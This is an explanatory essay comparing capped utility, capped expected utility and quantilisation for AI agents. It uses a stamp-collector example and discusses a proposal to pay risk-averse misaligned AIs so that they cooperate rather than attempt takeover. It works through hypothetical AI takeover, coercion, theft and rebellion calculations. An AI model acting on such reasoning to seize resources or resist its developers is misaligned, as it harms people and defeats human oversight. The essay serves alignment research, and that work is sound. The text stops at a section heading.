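# When Is Capping Reward or Expected Utility the Same as Quantilisation?

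## The two caps, the quantiliser and the example used throughout

An expected-utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a number, works out the average number each plan would bring, and takes the plan with the highest average. Decision theorists use it as a model of rational choice, and AI safety researchers use it as a simplified model of a capable machine with a goal. A well-known defect of the model is that the agent will take an extreme step for a small gain if nothing limits the numbers.

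Researchers have looked for agents that do a job adequately and then stop. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this aim mild optimisation. For example, an agent told to paint one car pink would do so without then pursuing tiny further gains in its score. One approach is to ignore utility above a ceiling, and another is to ignore *expected* utility above a ceiling. A third, quantilisation, replaces the search for the single best plan with a random draw from the better part of a range of plans that people already have reason to trust. All three weaken the incentive to go further, so one might suspect that some of them are equivalent.

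### Why an unlimited maximiser is a worry

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave an example of the problem on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). A company builds a system to maximise the balance of one bank account. The system searches through possible actions, predicts the balance after each, and takes the action with the highest predicted balance. The owner also cares about staying alive and about their family's welfare, but the system ranks actions only by the balance. Money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so almost everything trades off against almost everything else. In nearly any ordinary state of the world, the system could sacrifice something else for a slightly larger balance, and a more capable system finds more of these trades. Changing the goal to protect the twenty things the owner values most helps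 only partly, because the system can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

Miles says that nothing real behaves exactly like a utility maximiser, and that his examples resemble science fiction because they are thought experiments. But he claims that the better a real system approximates a maximiser, the more the maximiser's behaviour matters. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, gives a less extreme example. A person asked to calculate as many digits of pi as possible within a year will do reasonable things, but an optimising machine might work out that it could get many more digits by taking over another supercomputer.

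There is also a case for capping utility even when side effects aren't a concern. If utility can grow without limit, a large enough prize can outweigh any odds against it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* draws on a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that agents with unbounded utility, under reasonable assumptions about their beliefs, are open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look acceptable one at a time but together guarantee a loss.

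### Utility, reward and the three rules

Utility, written U, is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by the agent's own measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that such numbers can represent a person's comparisons between uncertain prospects if those comparisons obey certain axioms. One prospect is then at least as good as another exactly when its value is at least as high. The numbers form an interval scale, as temperatures do, so the zero point and the size of the unit are free choices. A cap of 100 therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the unit, and anyone who rescales the utilities must rescale the cap with them.

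Reward is a number that the agent receives for a step or a whole episode. A thought experiment in *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) helps to distinguish it from utility. A robot uses sensory data to build a model of the world, predicts what each action would lead to, and selects the action with the highest predicted number of stamps. Because the robot judges actions by their predicted outcomes in the world, Soares thinks it is a mistake to say that it really maximises an internal stamp counter. Tampering with the counter would bring in no stamps. An agent that maximises a reward signal, however, might gain by tampering with the signal. For a single decision without tampering, reward and utility play the same role, and the formulas below hold for both.

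A plan is one option open to the agent, and it may lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Its expected utility, E[U], is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A plan that yields 100 stamps with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing has E[U] = 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The two caps differ in whether the agent applies the limit before or after averaging. Under capped utility, the agent counts each outcome for at most some number c and then averages, so a plan's score is E[min(U, c)]. Miles describes a cap of this type for the bank account, where the utility is the balance or a million, whichever is smaller. Under capped expected utility, the agent averages first and then caps the average at c, so the score is min(E[U], c).

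It can matter a great deal whether the cap is applied before or after taking the expectation. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a paperclip-making satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, in this case nine paperclips. A 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. If each outcome were instead capped at nine, the same plan would score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent could still gain from a surer plan. A reader of Armstrong's post gave a more extreme example, a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble scores the maximum of nine under min(E[U], 9). Under E[min(U, 9)] it scores only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent would rather make nine paperclips.

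The capped utility of an outcome is never more than U or c, so its average is never more than E[U] or c. Hence E[min(U, c)] ≤ min(E[U], c) for every plan. The two scores are equal when none of the plan's possible outcomes exceeds the cap, and they can differ when some are above the cap and others below it.

Writers on the subject have not always distinguished between the two caps. The short definition on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, describes a satisficer as an agent that aims at a set level of utility, which fits either formula. Some of the disagreement under Armstrong's post comes from the same ambiguity. By the end of one exchange, he and a critic agreed that they had been using one word for two kinds of agent.

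A quantiliser also needs a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over plans that people trust to be fairly safe. It could, for instance, contain the plans a human would choose, each with the probability that a human would choose it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, in which the utility function pulls towards good outcomes and the base distribution pulls towards predictable methods. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that returns a random action from the top q proportion of the base distribution, sorted by expected utility. The proportion is measured by probability, not by the number of plans, so a plan that people often choose takes up more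 of the top tenth than a plan they hardly ever choose.

A random draw can be safer than a careful choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a sound apple, while someone who selects as hard as possible by a flawed standard may end up choosing only what is rotten. The comparison assumes that the heap is mostly sound, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested training a model to imitate people who do the task, or using a language model before any reinforcement learning, then sampling from it and keeping the samples with high scores. One commenter warned that language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, which may skew how they represent human behaviour.

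### Where the question comes from

The suspicion that a cap might amount to quantilisation comes from an online forum thread for basic questions about AI safety. A commenter had watched a video by Miles about bounded agents, whose utility has an upper limit. The commenter agreed that such an agent can still gain by raising the probability that it reaches the limit, and may take extreme steps for tiny improvements, but doubted that this made it as dangerous as an unbounded agent. An unbounded stamp collector would probably accept a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world, because the prize is so large. A bounded collector that is already almost certain to get its stamps has perhaps a billionth of a unit left to gain, so even a takeover scheme that works 99.9 per cent of the time may not be worth the risk.

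A commenter in the thread also asked what the agent would do if the cap applied to its expected utility instead of its utility. Past the cap it would have no incentive to chase small increases, but the commenter wondered whether something could still lead it to restructure the physical world on a massive scale. One reply was that this is simply a satisficer. Another participant had considered capping both the utility and the probability, thought that capping expected utility might be better, and then wondered whether they had "just reproduced quantization", evidently meaning quantilisation (quantization is the rounding of continuous values to discrete steps). Nobody in the thread worked out the answers.

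The guess is reasonable. Plans that reach the cap on expected utility all have the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another, much as a quantiliser has no favourite within its pool of acceptable plans. To choose among them, the agent needs a tie-breaking rule. A commenter under Armstrong's post had already made this point about satisficers, but the thread did not specify a rule.

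### Five plans for a stamp collector

Suppose an agent collects stamps, its utility is the number of stamps it obtains, and the cap c is 100. It has five plans, each with a base probability that describes how often a trusted person in the same position would choose it. All the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short, and the 1% base probability of seizing a factory is unrealistically high.

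| Plan | Base probability | Outcome | E[U] | E[min(U, 100)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small purchase | 0.50 | 50 stamps for certain | 50 | 50 |
| B, ordinary order | 0.30 | 100 stamps with probability 0.9, else none | 90 | 90 |
| C, larger order | 0.15 | 120 stamps with probability 0.95, else none | 114 | 95 |
| D, lottery gamble | 0.04 | 10,000 stamps with probability 0.02, else none | 200 | 2 |
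| E, seizing the factories | 0.01 | 1,000,000 stamps with probability 0.999, else none | 999,000 | 99.9 |

Plan D shows the difference between the caps most clearly. Its average is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 stamps, which a cap on expected utility cuts to 100, the highest score available. A cap on each outcome reduces the jackpot to 100 before averaging, so the plan scores only 0.02 × 100 = 2. The two caps agree for plans A and B because neither plan can yield more than 100 stamps.

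An agent with no cap chooses plan E, whose average is almost 5,000 times that of the runner-up, the lottery. The lottery leaves the collector with nothing 98 times in 100 but still beats both sensible orders on average. Even the trusted person's average is misleading. The five plans bring an average of about 10,067 stamps when weighted by the base probabilities, but 9,990 of those come from the rare seizure of the factories, and half of all draws bring exactly 50. Capping each outcome at 100 lowers the weighted average to about 67.

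The table has no column for damage because the agent's utility counts only stamps. Suppose plan E does harm h and the other plans do none. A person who chooses according to the base distribution causes an expected harm of 0.01h, while an agent that always takes E causes h, a hundred times as much.

### What "equivalent" can mean

In the strictest sense, two rules are equivalent if they choose every plan with the same probability. Everything else then matches too, including the expected number of stamps and the expected harm. When one of the rules is a quantiliser, a claim of equivalence must also specify q. The claim is fairly weak if q is chosen after looking at the table to make a capped agent and a quantiliser agree on these five plans. A stronger claim would fix q beforehand and hold for other sets of plans too.

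Someone concerned with safety may only need both rules to obey the same cost bound. A quantiliser never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so no hidden expected cost grows by more than that factor. With q = 0.2, the factor is five, and plan E can have a probability of at most 0.05. An agent can respect this limit without being a quantiliser. For example, an agent that ignores stamps and copies the trusted person chooses E with probability 0.01, which is within the limit, but it does not improve on that person's choices.

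People also compare agents by their expected result, but agents with the same expected result can behave very differently. An agent that always takes plan B averages 90 stamps. So does an agent that takes plan A almost every time and seizes the factories about once in 25,000 decisions. If each outcome is capped at 100 stamps, the first agent still averages 90, but the second averages only about 50.

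## Capping the utility of each outcome

An agent that scores its plans by E[min(U, c)] still picks the plan with the highest average capped utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this on Arbital with an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, which is the same as counting pink cars with a cap of one. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that it leaves at least one car pink. The agent therefore prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999, and would prefer one with 0.99999 to both.

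Utility is capped at 1, but in an uncertain world the agent's expected utility never quite reaches 1. Yudkowsky argues that if for every plan there is a slightly better one that needs one more erg of energy (a tiny unit), the agent has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe. Even for an agent that wants only one pink car, the best plan could be to convert everything within reach into pink cars, because this makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink.

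### From the largest prize to the surest one

Some short algebra shows what the agent is doing. The capped utility of an outcome equals c minus the shortfall, where the shortfall is the amount by which the outcome falls below c, or zero if it doesn't. Taking averages gives

E[min(U, c)] = c − E[shortfall].

Maximising capped utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected shortfall. The larger order (plan C) fails 5 per cent of the time, so with a cap of 100 stamps its expected shortfall is 5 stamps. Seizing the factories (plan E) fails 0.1 per cent of the time, so its expected shortfall is 0.1 stamps. The agent chooses E, which has an expected capped utility of 99.9, compared with 95 for C.

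If every outcome either reaches the cap or is worth nothing, the agent maximises the probability of reaching the cap. This is not quite true when some outcomes lie in between. With a cap of 100 stamps, for instance, a plan that is certain to yield 99 stamps scores 99 and beats a plan with a 98 per cent chance of 100, which scores 98, even though the first plan never reaches the cap.

The cap does stop huge prizes from making unlikely gambles attractive. The score of the lottery gamble, plan D, falls from 200 to 2, and it would still be 2 if the jackpot were a trillion stamps. More generally, an agent that already has a plan worth 95 can gain at most 5 by switching, so it will reject any plan with less than a 95 per cent chance of success, whatever the prize.

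A cap also lets the designer discourage an extreme plan with a much smaller penalty. Suppose the designer applies the cap and then subtracts a penalty from the score of any plan that involves seizing property. A penalty of 5 stamps is enough to put E below C, because their capped scores differ by only 4.9. Without the cap, the penalty would have to exceed 998,886 stamps. But this only works for harms that the designer wrote into the score, because the cap itself does not penalise the harm h from the factory seizure.

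### Is a capped agent less dangerous?

The forum commenter whose question started this discussion thought that a capped agent would still be less dangerous in practice than an uncapped one. The five plans seem to be evidence against this, since both agents seize the factories, but that result depends on the ordinary order, plan C, being rather unreliable. If plan C succeeded with probability 0.9995 instead of 0.95, its capped score would rise to 99.95, which beats the 99.9 for seizing the factories, so the capped agent would place the order. An uncapped agent would still seize the factories, because the more reliable order would bring an average of only about 120 stamps.

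So the commenter was right about cases like this one. Suppose an ordinary plan reaches the cap with probability p, an extreme plan reaches it with probability s, and both yield nothing if they fail. The capped agent then prefers the ordinary plan exactly when p is greater than s. If the ordinary plan falls short of the cap even when it succeeds, its probability of success must exceed s by enough to make up for the lower utility.

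A more capable agent might be better at both kinds of plan. It could check its orders more carefully, find a more reliable seller, and become more confident that it has counted its stamps correctly, all of which raise p. It could also get better at seizing factories, which raises s. If the success rate of plan E rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, plan E scores 99.99 and overtakes the improved order again. We can't tell from the formula alone which probability will grow faster.

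The commenter guessed that plans to take over the world are complicated and fragile compared with rechecking a small order, partly because people would resist. People might even commit in advance to destroying what the agent values if a takeover attempt fails. This is plausible for an agent whose opponents can still hurt it, but much less reassuring for an agent so powerful that resistance hardly affects its chances.

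The agent also doesn't have to choose between the two plans. It could place the order and seize the factories only if the order fails. If the two failures are independent, and the agent finds out about the failed order in time, this combined plan fails with probability 0.0005 × 0.001, or one in two million. Its score is 99.99995, higher than that of either plan alone. The agent would then seize the factories about once in 2,000 decisions, far less often than an uncapped agent would, but it would still keep the extreme plan as a backup. The capped agent would leave that plan out altogether only if even keeping it in reserve carried a penalty or put the stamps at risk.

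A capped agent is not always safer than an uncapped one. Suppose an agent that values stamps has only two options. A legitimate auction brings 200 stamps with probability 0.9, while threatening a dealer brings exactly 100 stamps with probability 0.9999. Without a cap, the auction has the higher expected utility, at 180 against 99.99. A cap of 100 lowers the auction's expected utility to 90, so the agent threatens the dealer. Capping utility makes an agent care more about certainty, which coercion can provide. The cap helps when the dangerous plans have a small chance of a large payoff, but it can hurt when they reliably bring a modest one.

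### A smooth cap

A hard cap gives full weight to the hundredth stamp and none to the next. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a smoother version for AI systems in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want developers to train AIs so that each extra unit of resources, such as money or computing power, matters less to the AI than the one before. Their recommended utility function is

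u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. With α = 0.01, their main example, $100 has a utility of about 0.63 and $1,000 has a utility of about 0.99995. Everything from there to control of the universe is worth only the remaining 0.00005.

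Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. "Constant" means that the agent accepts and rejects the same bets however rich it is. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies each exponential term by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Under a hard cap on total wealth, by contrast, an agent whose wealth is safely above the cap no longer cares about further gains, so a promised payment gives it no reason to cooperate.

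The proposal is meant to make it possible to win the cooperation of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, by offering it resources. Suppose such an AI cares about paperclips, can turn resources into paperclips at a fixed rate, and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it values every extra paperclip equally, it will reject any offer of less than half the universe. Forethought points out that an offer that large would be ruinous to honour, would leave the AI able to seize the rest, and would probably not be believable.

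A CARA agent will cooperate for a much smaller payment. In the paper's main example, the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and otherwise leave it with nothing. It thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promised and a 49 per cent chance that they will pay nothing. However large the prize for a successful takeover, its utility is at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when exp(−0.01x) is less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. So x must be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18, and an offer of $394 is enough.

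That sum is the present value of all the payments. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, it is equivalent to about ten cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, Forethought puts the cost at about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1 per cent of what leading laboratories charge for their best models in 2026. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, in case the developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its confidence in a takeover.

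The same steps give a general formula. If the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful takeover with probability s, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − s)).

The formula has an answer only when p is greater than s, meaning that the payment is more certain than the takeover. This same condition separated the ordinary order from the factory seizure. The price rises slowly as the two probabilities approach each other. With s at 0.5, the AI would need about $622 when p is 0.501 and about $1,312 when p is 0.500001.

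Making α 10,000 times smaller makes the required payment 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million or $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable AI. A larger α makes a takeover less attractive but petty theft more attractive. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51 per cent chance of $394 for cooperating with a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09. With α = 0.1, stealing has about 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51, so the AI steals. As in the example of the threatened stamp dealer, the agent prefers a small crime because its gain is more certain.

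A smooth cap can also restrain an agent less than a hard one does, as the stamp collector example shows. With stamps in place of dollars and α = 0.01, seizing the factories is worth 0.999. The improved order for 120 stamps is worth only about 0.70, despite its success rate of 0.9995, because 120 stamps lie well below the flat part of the curve. For the order to win, it would have to yield about 760 stamps, or α would have to be above roughly 0.063. The ordinary plan must therefore be more likely to succeed than the extreme one and also yield enough stamps to reach the flat part of the curve.

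### Objections and replies

The main limitation, which Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge, is that an AI would rebel if it were so confident of a successful takeover that nobody could make it more confident of being paid. For example, an AI that gives itself a 99.9 per cent chance of success would have to be more than 99.9 per cent confident of payment. They reply in Forethought that less powerful AIs will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during its training. Those AIs would have to consider monitoring, the possibility that an apparent opportunity is a test, and the possibility that their training run fails. Developers could pay them to reveal their misalignment or do safety research, and use the results to align the more powerful systems that follow. The smooth cap is therefore meant to protect people during this period, and the argument depends on using that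 time well.

They raise several other objections themselves. One is that a misaligned AI might spend its wages on preparing a rebellion. They reply that the sums are small, and that such AIs will probably be running companies and advising governments anyway, so ten cents a day adds little to their power. Another is that an outsider could bribe the AI, but the bound on utility helps here. If the AI has a 51 per cent expectation of $394 from its developers and at most a 50 per cent expectation of payment from somebody else, it will favour its developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

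A more serious difficulty is that the function has an upper bound but no lower one, so it limits the influence of huge prizes but not of large losses. Each additional unit of loss counts for more than the last. Forethought describes an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with the same α of 0.01. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of it contributes −4.85 to expected utility, while blue paperclips can contribute at most 1.

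Such an AI might want to take over the world to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and that its wages would let it do some softening. In their example, the catastrophe is the creation of 2,000 red paperclips, and there is a 20 per cent risk of it unless a takeover succeeds. Rebelling succeeds half the time, which leaves a 10 per cent risk. Cooperating leaves the full 20 per cent risk, but in 51 per cent of those cases the AI has been able to soften the catastrophe by making 394 blue paperclips, so the chance of an unsoftened catastrophe is only 9.8 per cent. A softened catastrophe is about 2 per cent as bad for the AI as an unsoftened one, so cooperating carries the equivalent of a 9.998 per cent risk, slightly less than the 10 per cent from rebelling. The AI therefore cooperates, and a higher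 wage would widen the gap.

Thornley and MacAskill are less confident about an AI that refuses instructions because it fears a catastrophe. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Payment can offset moderate increases in risk, but they concede that it does not fully solve the problem. To follow an instruction that multiplied a very small risk by 1,000, the AI would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it would receive and spend its wages even in a catastrophe. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with an AI whose goal is to follow instructions within rules, since causing a catastrophe would be an egregious act of disobedience for that AI.

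Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe looks unwise, but they argue that the preference is stable even in a clever AI. This is because a CARA agent is an expected-utility maximiser and satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice. If its probabilities are coherent, it is safe from the usual Dutch books. The prospect of facing many similar gambles does not give it a reason to change either, since a CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

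Forethought rejects capping something easier to control, such as points that the developers award. An AI could be risk-averse about points while also caring about paperclips, and nothing would cap the utility it gets from paperclips. Real resources are useful for nearly any goal, so Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training an AI to be risk-averse about resources would also make it risk-averse about whatever it ultimately wants. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the AI would be trained on small bets but would need to remain risk-averse when it had an opportunity to take over the world.

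### Can language models learn it?

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to teach the CARA function with α = 0.01 to four open language models, two Qwen and two Gemma, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. They wrote twelve "constitutions", short lists of first-person statements describing a risk-averse character. They varied the number of worked examples, whether the constitution described what the character is or what procedure it follows, and whether it listed values of the utility function. Three more constitutions served as controls, describing a risk-neutral character, a risk-seeking one, and an unrelated one who looks after a small mineral museum.

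During training, the model answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, then assigned a probability to each token of the answer. Training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that the model would behave as if the constitution were always in its prompt. Training ran for 500 steps on 960 different questions, none of which were menus of gambles.

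The test used such menus. In one item, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses the full $70,000. The smaller, surer gain has the higher expected utility under the CARA function, and Dhoot and colleagues call it the "cooperate" option. They measured how often each model chose this option in 600 items with medium, high and astronomical stakes. They also trained the models with three older methods that use worked answers or preferences in the format of the test. The last column below gives the best result from those three methods, averaged over the three levels of stakes.

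| Model | Before training | After training, best constitution | Same constitution in the prompt | Best method trained on the test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it through training. The wording mattered too. On Gemma-4-31B, the twelve constitutions produced cooperation rates from 45 to 90.5 per cent. On every model, constitutions that described a character worked better than those that prescribed a procedure. The controls suggest that the content about risk caused the change. With the risk-seeking constitution, Gemma-4-31B cooperated in only 3 per cent of cases.

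Gemma-4-31B's result looks less impressive in other tests. To check that the models had not merely learned to avoid risk, Dhoot and colleagues included 64 items in which a favourable gamble was the right choice for a CARA agent. Gemma-4-31B got all 64 right before training and none afterwards. When it had to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it never put anything into the gamble. At least in these formats, the model with the highest cooperation rate had become far more cautious than the target function requires. The two Qwen models did much better in these tests, and also outperformed all three older methods when the researchers changed the format of the risky choices. As an unintended side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

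In these menus, the large prize always had a lower probability of success than the cooperate option, as in the lottery gamble, so the test measured whether the models had stopped choosing long shots. It could not measure what they would choose when the extreme plan is the most reliable one, as with the seizure of the factories. A perfectly trained CARA agent would choose the extreme plan in that case, so a higher score on the test would not show that a model would avoid it.

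### Comparison with a quantiliser

With the original five plans, the agent with the hard cap always seizes the factories (plan E), which the trusted person does 1 per cent of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that ranked plans by the same capped score would seize them 10 per cent of the time, because plan E would fill one tenth of its pool. Plan C would fill the rest, so the quantiliser would place the larger order the other 90 per cent of the time.

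The two agree if q is 0.01, since the pool then contains only plan E. But a small change in the table changes this value. If the larger order succeeds with probability 0.9995, the capped agent always chooses C, which has a base probability of 0.15, and the matching q is 0.15. The cap is 100 stamps in both cases, so c alone does not determine q.

The capped agent also lacks the quantiliser's bound on expected harm. Suppose there is a sixth plan that reaches the cap with probability 0.99999 and that a trusted person would choose once in a billion decisions. If nothing else scores as high, the capped agent takes it every time, a billion times as often as the person would. No value of q fixed in advance bounds this ratio, because the agent ignores the base distribution. The agent seldom has a tie to break at random, since small differences in probability almost always leave one best plan. Ties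 are even rarer with the smooth function, which never becomes completely flat.

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal is thus a form of expected-utility maximisation with an unusual utility function, whereas a quantiliser is designed not to choose the highest-scoring plan most of the time. In training, if the agent is choosing between gambles with known probabilities, the trainer can calculate which one has the highest expected utility under the CARA function and reward that choice. A quantiliser has to choose several different plans with the right frequencies, so the trainer can't tell from a single choice within its pool whether it is behaving correctly. The trainer would also need a base distribution to compare those frequencies with, and how to train an agent to quantilise is still an open question.

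## Capping the expected utility of each plan

With a cap of 100 stamps on expected utility, the small purchase (plan A) scores 50 and the ordinary order (plan B) scores 90. The larger order (plan C), the lottery gamble (plan D) and seizing the factories (plan E) average 114, 200 and 999,000 stamps, so each scores 100. The agent will choose one of these three, but the formula doesn't determine which.

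If at least one plan averages 100 or more, all plans that do so tie for the top score and the agent will accept any of them, so it is a satisficer. If every plan averages less than 100, the cap has no effect and the agent takes the plan with the highest average, as an ordinary maximiser would.

The cap removes the incentive to seek ever greater certainty, which Yudkowsky described in his car-painting example. On Arbital he also considers an agent that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which here means a 0.95 probability that at least one car ends up pink. This agent gains nothing by raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it can paint a car and stop. But it may also choose a plan with a probability of 0.99999999, however extreme the plan's methods. Yudkowsky concludes that the rule permits mild optimisation but does not exclude extremely optimised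 solutions.

Changing the cap doesn't exclude seizing the factories either. With a cap of 50 stamps, all five plans tie. At 90 the small purchase drops out, at 100 the ordinary order does too, and at 150 only the lottery and the factories are left. At 500 the agent has to seize the factories, because no other plan averages that much. Raising the cap removes the plans with the lowest averages first, so it never removes the plan with the highest average, which here is the destructive one.

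This partly answers the forum commenter's question of whether such an agent could still have an incentive to restructure the physical world on a massive scale. The agent has this incentive if nothing less drastic reaches the cap. Otherwise, it has no reason either to restructure the world or to avoid doing so.

### Breaking the tie

A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that a maximiser with two equally good plans faces the same problem. The reply was that exact ties are rare for a maximiser in the real world and much more common for a satisficer. A satisficer's behaviour is therefore undefined until somebody adds a tie-breaking rule, and in the stamp example the outcome depends on which rule is chosen.

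| Tie-breaking rule | Plan chosen | Probability of seizing the factories |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptable plan, searching from A to E | C | 0 |
| First acceptable plan, searching from E to A | E | 1 |
| Highest uncapped average | E | 1 |
| Highest average with each outcome capped at 100 | E | 1 |
| Lowest uncapped average | C | 0 |
| Equal chance for each tied plan | C, D or E | 1/3 |

The rule that prefers the lowest average may not lead to reasonable behaviour, although it looks promising here. Someone raised both the rule and this doubt in the forum discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* Adding an option to the example supports the doubt. If the collector could also rob a dealer and be certain of getting exactly 100 stamps, the agent would choose the robbery because it would have a lower average than the larger order.

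A designer might instead tell the agent to reach its target as quickly as possible. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested this, and another replied that the agent would then be maximising speed. Any rule that ranks the tied plans by a second measure and takes the best likewise makes the agent a maximiser of that measure. If the measure is speed, the agent may take extreme steps to finish slightly sooner.

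Searching in a fixed order avoids this, but the result then depends on the order. In a comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), a reader listed three things that determine what a satisficer does: a function that scores each solution, a threshold, and the order in which the agent considers solutions. The reader called a satisficer well-behaved if it starts with the solutions that take the least effort and do the least harm, and works up to those with the most. An agent asked to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. It would almost certainly never consider destroying the sun.

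For this to work, somebody has to measure harm well enough to rank the plans, and the cap doesn't help with that. Ranking them by effort alone is a poor substitute. Another reader warned that if "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" are almost equally easy, the agent may take whichever comes up first in its search. In Armstrong's view, nothing in the formal definition of a satisficer requires it to do the minimum and leave the rest of the world alone, as people imagine it would, so designers have to specify this themselves. Armstrong (2015) tried to do so in *Creating a satisficer* by having one agent design the satisficer and a second agent, with a largely opposed goal, decide whether to allow it.

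Drawing at random makes the agent less predictable but not necessarily safer. If C, D and E are equally likely, the agent seizes the factories a third of the time, about 33 times as often as the trusted person does. The probability of a seizure also depends on how someone lists the plans. If the list has separate entries for seizing the factories on Monday and on Tuesday, four plans are tied and the probability rises to a half. To avoid this, the agent needs weights that give a plan the same total probability however finely the list divides it. The base distribution provides such weights.

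### Where the two caps differ

To compare the two caps exactly, it helps to use the shortfall from the previous section along with its opposite. Call the amount by which an outcome exceeds the cap its overshoot, which is zero if the outcome does not exceed the cap. Every outcome's utility is then c minus its shortfall plus its overshoot, so

E[U] = c − E[shortfall] + E[overshoot].

A cap on each outcome removes the overshoot before averaging and leaves c − E[shortfall]. A cap on the average lets the overshoot make up for the shortfall, but never by more than the whole shortfall. The difference between the two scores is therefore

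min(E[U], c) − E[min(U, c)] = min(E[shortfall], E[overshoot]).

Neither quantity on the right can be negative, which fits the earlier result that capping each outcome never gives the higher score. The formula also gives the size of the gap between the two scores. They are equal exactly when the expected shortfall or the expected overshoot is zero, which means that the plan's possible outcomes are either all at or below the cap or all at or above it.

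| Plan | Expected shortfall | Expected overshoot | E[min(U, 100)] | min(E[U], 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 19 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| D | 98 | 198 | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| E | 0.1 | 998,900.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |

The lottery has by far the largest difference, at 98 stamps. This is close to the maximum, since a plan that never leaves the collector with a negative number of stamps can fall at most 100 short of the cap.

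Plans C and D show what is good and bad about capping the average. The larger order fails 5 per cent of the time, but it usually brings 20 stamps above the cap, which more than makes up for the failures. The agent can therefore accept the order without trying to make it more certain. Armstrong wanted this sort of tolerance in his paperclip-making satisficer, so that it would not obsessively count its paperclips. But the same tolerance lets a jackpot make up for a 98 per cent chance of getting nothing. A commenter on his post argued that such an agent is hardly a satisficer, because people expect a satisficer to ignore small chances of gains far above its target. Any cap on the average that admits the order also admits the lottery, because the lottery has the higher average.

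If a plan's outcome is certain, its expected utility is the utility of that outcome, so the two caps give the same score, min(U, c). They differ only in how they treat risk, so an example without uncertainty can't show which one an agent is using.

### Why no utility function gives the same rule

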